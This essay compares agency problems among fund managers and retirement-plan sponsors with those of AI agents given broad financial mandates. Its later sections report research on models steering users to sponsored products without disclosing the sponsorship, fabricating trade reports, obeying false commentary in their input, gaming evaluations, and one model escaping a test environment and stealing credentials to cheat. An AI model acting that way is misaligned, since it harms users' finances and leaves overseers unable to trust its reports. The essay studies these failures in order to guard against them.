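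The payments were small, but the suits may also have led employers who were never sued to cut fees. If a plan cuts its costs by 0.1 percentage points because it fears a suit, an employee with $70,000 in the plan saves $70 a year. Employers said they were reacting to the threat. In a survey described in InvestmentNews' *Lawsuits push 401(k) plan sponsors to cut fees* (2018), about 83 percent had reviewed their plan's fees in the past year, and more than 40 percent of those had lowered them. Sanzenbacher (2026), in *A Major Change May Be in the Works for Your 401(k)’s Oversight*, thinks the suits are the likely reason 401(k) fees have fallen.

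It is hard to say how much of the fall in retirement plan fees the lawsuits caused. Fund fees also fell for savers outside these plans, and plan fees fell at plans of every size, although small plans are rarely sued. Suits against large employers may have frightened some small ones into cutting fees, but competition and cheap index funds would probably have lowered fees a good deal anyway. Still, the evidence that lawsuits reduced fees is stronger for retirement plans than for mutual funds.

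### Copied complaints and cautious menus

Employers reply that many suits have little to do with how well they ran their plans. More than a dozen of the suits filed in early 2026 challenged the same family of target-date funds, and many complaints used nearly the same words and graphics. Bove estimates that 60 to 65 percent of fee suits survive the first attempt to dismiss them. The employer must then hand over documents, which can cost $5 million to $10 million, according to Kent Mason of Davis & Harman. At that cost, even an employer certain to win would save at least $2 million by settling for $3 million.

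Based on that arithmetic, lawyers seem to have a reason to bring weak cases, at least when the employer is likely to settle. Schlichter's firm disagrees, saying lawyers have no reason to bring weak cases they expect to lose. Some suits do recover a lot. The firm's case against Pentegra, which ran a plan for many employers, settled for $48.5 million, or about $1,138 per person.

About one in four large 401(k) plans has been sued over fees or performance in the past decade, even though large plans usually have the lowest fees. Suing them can still recover more money because they hold more assets. An overcharge of 0.02 percent in a $5 billion plan costs its members $1 million a year, while an overcharge of 1 percent in a $5 million plan costs $50,000. Lawyers who work for a share of the recovery will take the first case but not the second, which leaves the employees who pay the highest fee rates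 with little protection.

Mason also says that employers now choose "more vanilla" investments to avoid trouble. Fund managers herd to protect their careers in a similar way, but the employers' caution may help clients more than it hurts them. An employer that replaces expensive active funds with index funds out of fear has probably made a good decision, though for a bad reason. The harm would be greater if employers stopped offering unusual investments that suited their employees, or stopped offering plans at all.

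### What judges can check

Judges are fairly good at finding out whether a committee met, compared prices, questioned its adviser and disclosed who was paying whom. They are much worse at deciding whether a 0.56 percent fee was fair, or whether Intel was right to give up some gains for protection against a crash. They would be judging with hindsight, and even experts need decades of returns to tell skill from luck.

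In June 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for Quest Diagnostics, whose employees complained that its plan had kept two underperforming funds. Simpson Thacher's *Third Circuit* (2026) explains that the plan's committee had met regularly with its adviser, questioned the data, replaced some funds and put others on a watch list. This process was enough for Quest to win, regardless of the funds' returns.

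An employer can go through these steps mainly to protect itself, so a good record doesn't prove good judgment. Following the steps does make some failures less likely, such as paying retail prices for years because nobody checked. Careful review is less useful at a mutual fund. A retirement committee that finds a cheaper fund can switch to it, but a mutual fund's directors almost never replace the company that created the fund, so they have little power to bargain over its fee.

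## What the evidence predicts for AI agents with broad mandates

People are starting to give AI agents the kind of discretion they give fund managers. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. She hasn't said which risks it may take, when it must ask permission, or whether it may pass work to other agents. She will see the balance but probably few of the decisions that produced it.

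The deployer is the firm that configures the agent and offers it to users. It may not be the developer that trained the model. Like a fund company, the deployer decides how the service works and may earn more from some of the user's choices than from others.

Findings about fund managers show the conditions under which agents fail their principals, but they don't prove anything about software. In the table below, "measured" means researchers have observed the problem in AI systems. "Analogy" means AI agents seem to meet the condition, but the only evidence for the prediction comes from finance. "Untested" means it is unclear whether AI agents meet the condition.

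| Problem in finance | What produces it | Does an AI agent meet the condition? | Evidence in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased recommendations | The seller earns more from one product | Yes, if the deployer takes commissions or sponsorship | Measured |
| Favored clients | One firm serves clients who are worth different amounts to it | Yes | Measured for richer and poorer users |
| Herding | Shared information, or fear of being wrong alone | Shared information and training, but no career | Measured, mostly in simulation |
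| Gambling when behind | Pay that rewards gains more than it punishes losses | Depends on training | Untested |
| Flattering reports | The manager can influence what clients see | Often | Measured in tests of ability, analogy for investment returns |
| Closet indexing | Clients can't see how much work they are paying for | Yes | Analogy |
| Weak investor discipline | Bad service is hard to notice and compare | Yes | Analogy |
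| Costly layers of delegation | Each layer can blame the next | Agents can use other agents, but have no job to protect | Untested |

The closest equivalent of closet indexing would be a deployer that charges for its best model but answers most requests with a cheaper one without telling users. They would struggle to notice, as Henderson's retail investors did when the firm stopped actively managing their funds.

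### When the deployer has something to sell

The best evidence concerns conflicts of interest. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested language models as assistants on a flight-booking site. Each model had to recommend one of two similar flights from New York to Mumbai. One cost $500 to $699, and the other, from an airline that sponsored the site, cost $1,200 to $1,500. The system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, encouraged the model to favor sponsors but did not require it.

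Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. These four models date from late 2025 and most of the others are older, so the figures may not describe current models. The user would pay $750 more for the site to earn $135, assuming prices at the midpoint of each range and a 10 percent commission.

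Human brokers sell more of whatever pays them more, but the models showed no such consistent pattern when Wu and colleagues told them the site's commission was 1, 10 or 20 percent. The models seem to have been following the deployer's suggestion more than pursuing its revenue. If so, the deployer can remove much of the bias by changing the instructions. Many models recommended the sponsored flight less often when the prompt told them to act only in the customer's interest. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often after any such added instruction, in many cases over 90 percent of the time.

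The deployer's instructions are a weaker excuse for the models' behavior in another of the tests. Models were instructed to promote two payday lenders, which offer short-term and very expensive loans, only when they believed it was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested still recommended the lenders to users in financial trouble at least 60 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did.

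The same model did much worse at disclosure. In a test where users had already chosen another airline, models often brought up the sponsored flight anyway. When they did, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to mention the sponsorship in 95 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the user and the prompt, and GPT-5.1 in 81 to 99 percent, though both nearly always gave the price. A model that usually resists a conflict of interest may therefore still not tell the user that one exists. The exact rates should be treated with some caution, because the prompts had not asked for disclosure and another language model judged the answers.

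Models also treated users differently according to how well off they seemed. On average, they recommended the expensive flight to 64 percent of users with jobs such as surgeon or lawyer, and to 49 percent of those with jobs such as warehouse worker. Neither group had agreed to be overcharged, though overcharging the rich may seem less objectionable.

### A chatbot that recommends the worse fund

Wu and colleagues measured what models recommended, but not whether people would follow the advice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested that with an investment choice that had a right answer. Participants decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent at the end, and the other charged 6 units and 3 percent. Whatever the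 index did, an investor's final amount was proportional to

(amount invested each period − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee).

Someone investing 45 units each period ends up with 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 in the first fund and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 in the second, which is about 3 percent less. The second fund is better for anyone investing 67 units or more.

Without advice, 64 percent of participants chose the better of two funds. Others first talked to an adviser that the experimenters had randomly assigned to promote one of the funds.

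| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot provided by a bank with a stated interest | 90% | 35% |
| Human with a stated interest | 80% | 49% |

The chatbot helped people substantially when it promoted the better fund and hurt them even more when it promoted the worse one. It was also more persuasive than the human advisers, who were ordinary participants. In a smaller test with professional financial advisers, the chatbot was still more persuasive, but by a smaller margin.

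Telling participants about the bank's interest made no measurable difference. The disclosure was vague, though. Participants learned that someone would receive a bonus depending on their choice, but not how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. A warning that named the fund might have worked better.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which identified the better fund 99 percent of the time when Greubel and colleagues asked it neutrally, so its bad advice came from its instructions, not from a lack of skill. Researchers can rarely separate the two as cleanly in human advisers, because they can't rerun the same conversation without the commission.

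### Agents that trade users' money

In both experiments, the user still made the final decision. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that placed trades themselves. Barton and colleagues built the two platforms they studied, so they have an interest in the results, although many are unflattering. The first platform had 3,505 accounts that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. The second had more than 500 agents between June and August, mostly trading in simulated accounts at live prices.

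Users on both platforms set five sliders, including risk and trading frequency, and could write a strategy in ordinary language. Agents on the second platform could also use leverage, which multiplies gains and losses. With leverage of 5, a 1 percent price fall costs 5 percent of the money at stake.

Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how volatile the market had been over the previous day. Median leverage was 5 in every group, although prices in the most volatile group moved 5.7 times as much as in the calmest. If hourly price changes are independent, a typical daily move at that leverage would be about 7.5 percent of the stake in the calmest group and 43 percent in the most volatile. The platform had to close 0.7 percent of positions in the calmest group and 4.3 percent in the most volatile because losses had nearly used up the stake. A real exchange would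 have closed these positions sooner, because the simulation allowed larger losses.

A fund manager might take such risks because she shares in the gains and not the losses. These agents weren't paid that way, and the users' settings explained their leverage much better than recent gains or losses did. Their leverage looks more like the result of a badly designed default than a gamble for a bonus. This is only weak evidence that AI agents don't gamble when they are behind, because nobody rewarded these agents for catching up.

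Barton and colleagues' evidence only partly supports their conclusion that the system around a model shapes its behavior more than the user's written strategy does. On the first platform, the frequency slider limited how much an agent traded even when the written strategy demanded more. On the second, written strategies routinely overrode the slider, and agents told what leverage to use mostly complied. A user who sets trading frequency to "low" may therefore wrongly assume that the agent cannot trade more often.

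The lists the platform showed agents also influenced what they bought. Agents saw the three coins that had risen most and chose the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was just off the list. This influence resembles a fund company's power over a retirement plan's menu. By analogy, a deployer could steer users' money by selling places on such a list, without giving the agent biased instructions.

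Asking agents to be careful did not work. Some prompts had them calculate how far the price could fall before they lost their stake. Agents that stated this figure still took positions of the same size, and the platform had to close 5.8 percent of their positions, compared with 1.2 percent for the others. By contrast, Barton and colleagues estimate that automatically closing each position after a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain would have improved returns by an average of 0.39 percentage points per position. This fits the finding that trading restrictions can achieve what a manager's pay contract can't. Even with these limits, the agents would not have made money.

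In one week in August, 15 percent of the agents on the second platform made a profit, compared with 53 percent of human traders on the same exchange. The human figure may be inflated because those traders came from a leaderboard. An agent's ranking in one period barely predicted its ranking in the next, so past results did not help in choosing one. Luck also mattered a great deal. In one test, two identical agents ran on schedules 15 minutes apart, and one lost $88 while the other gained $21.

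### Many agents making the same mistake

Of the 3,454 active accounts on the first platform, 1,544 bought the same coin within an hour on March 1. All of them used the same language model. Fund managers sometimes herd because they fear that being wrong alone will hurt their careers, but these agents had no careers.

Agents that use different models may also act alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between a stock's price and its fair value, then measured how closely the remaining parts matched. The match was closer between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

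This matters because independent errors cancel out in a crowd, while shared errors remain. If each of N agents makes errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

Adding agents averages out their independent errors but not the errors they share. Ross and colleagues estimated the variance of each error (σ²) at 0.021 and the covariance between errors (ρσ²) at 0.010. With 100 agents, the variance of the average error would be about 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if their errors were independent. A pension plan that spread its money across many AI-run funds might therefore be much less diversified than it looked, even if every agent was loyal.

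The link with capability is less certain than the published statistics suggest. The study compared 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The strongest model it lists is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the trend may not continue in newer models.

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single stock. Prices stayed closer to fair value as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every agent read the same false commentary claiming that the stock's stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high, pricing errors in an all-AI market were five to seven times those in a market with only random traders. The commentary also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested whether they would obey instructions in something they read. In a real market, other traders could also have profited by betting against the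 agents.

### Gaming the evaluation

Fund managers can make their holdings look better than usual because they know when clients will look. An AI agent can similarly raise its score without doing the work if it can influence how the evaluator measures success. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks they can complete. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR did not regard the figures as robust. For example, a model that passed 60 of 100 tasks but cheated on 20 of those 60 would have a success rate of 60 percent if those 20 counted as passes and 40 percent if they counted as failures.

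Cheating can also harm outsiders. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped from a closed test environment, stole login credentials and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test.

These cases are good evidence that agents sometimes game tests of ability, but weaker evidence that an agent managing savings would disguise its losses, since it would have to control what clients see. Barton and colleagues did find that agents made things up. On the first platform, the share of trades involving fabrication fell from 13.3 to 6.1 percent over three weeks. On the second, agents reported income from a kind of payment that the simulation never made. Barton and colleagues therefore calculate profits from trading records rather than from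 agents' reports. Any client should do the same because, as Foster and Young noted of human managers, returns can look excellent until someone examines the positions behind them.

### Where the comparison with fund managers breaks down

An AI agent has no salary or career, so a client can't motivate it with a bonus or the threat of dismissal, but training can have a similar effect. Developers reward a model for outputs that score well, and it may learn whatever raises the score. The multitask problem then applies before the agent is deployed. If training rewards completed bookings and ignores whether the model disclosed a sponsor, it creates no incentive for disclosure.

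Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared this problem to an incomplete contract in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). A contract can't cover every situation, and neither can a reward function, the rule that scores a model's behavior in training. The economist Markus Brunnermeier also treats reward functions as incomplete. People can fill gaps in a contract using law and social norms, but a developer can't assume that a model will fill them in the same way. A broad mandate makes the problem harder because the agent will face more situations that the developer did not foresee.

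AI agents also differ from fund managers in that one design choice can affect every client, as with Schwab's robo-adviser. If a deployer adds a sentence to a system prompt that sends an extra 10 percent of a million travelers to a flight that costs $750 more, those travelers pay an extra $75 million in total. Unlike a robo-adviser that follows a fixed formula, an agent built on a language model can also argue for the product it recommends. But the deployer can correct the sentence for everyone at once.

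A deployer can record an AI agent's decisions and rerun them under different conditions, which is impossible with a human manager. This could make disloyalty much easier to detect. For example, an auditor could run a booking agent 100 times with a sponsor's instruction and 100 times without it, then compare how often it picks the sponsor's option. The difference between the two rates would have a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points, so a real gap of 20 points would usually stand out. It takes far longer to detect anything as clearly from a fund manager's returns.

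One replay proves little, however. When Barton and colleagues gave models each trading scenario three times, one model changed its choice in 35 percent of scenarios, and two others did so in 90 to 95 percent. The auditor also needs the system prompt and the records, which usually belong to the deployer. Pension plans likewise needed records held by others to check private equity fees.

### Who should owe the user loyalty

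A court can fine a dishonest broker or bar him from the industry, but software has no money or license to lose, so penalties have to fall on the firms behind it. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions that are hard to interpret. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and establish who is liable for harm.

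The experiments support part of this argument. Bonuses and threats have no obvious effect on an agent that earns nothing. But monitoring may be more promising than Kolt suggests, because Wu and colleagues detected bias by changing the instructions and counting the recommendations, without interpreting how the models reached them.

Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are more confident about existing arrangements. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), they argue that the ways software systems interact already help restrain agents, and that people should remain responsible for what their agents do. For example, a payment system can refuse an unauthorized purchase. Such checks work best when an agent exceeds its authority, and would not catch a booking agent that buys an overpriced flight with the user's permission.

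Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers whose agents act on a user's behalf, starting in fields such as finance and health care. The firms would have to

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent
- prevent the agent from steering users toward the firm's own products or partners in ways that materially harm them
- use the data the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she consents to something else
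- get her consent before certain high-stakes actions

They don't expect courts to create this duty from existing agency law, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent, and users have no direct control over developers or deployers. They want Congress to write it into a statute modeled on ERISA, which makes firms fiduciaries only to the extent that they perform certain functions. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, proposed in June 2026, would ban agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense, but it is still a discussion draft.

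Evidence from insurance sales gives some support to a duty of loyalty that goes beyond disclosure. Agents in India sidestepped a disclosure rule, while the prospect of a fiduciary duty led American brokers to sell better products. Disclosure may be even less useful with an AI agent, because the user often never sees the options it rejected.

A duty also needs someone able to enforce it. Genasci Smith and colleagues want firms to report serious incidents to the US Federal Trade Commission because users seldom notice this kind of steering and usually lose too little to sue over it. The failure of fee suits against mutual fund companies shows how little a duty can achieve on its own. Suits over retirement plans have recovered more, partly because judges can check how a committee made its decisions. Judges could check deployers in a similar way if the law required deployers to keep their system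 prompts and records, and to test their agents with and without the sponsor's instructions.
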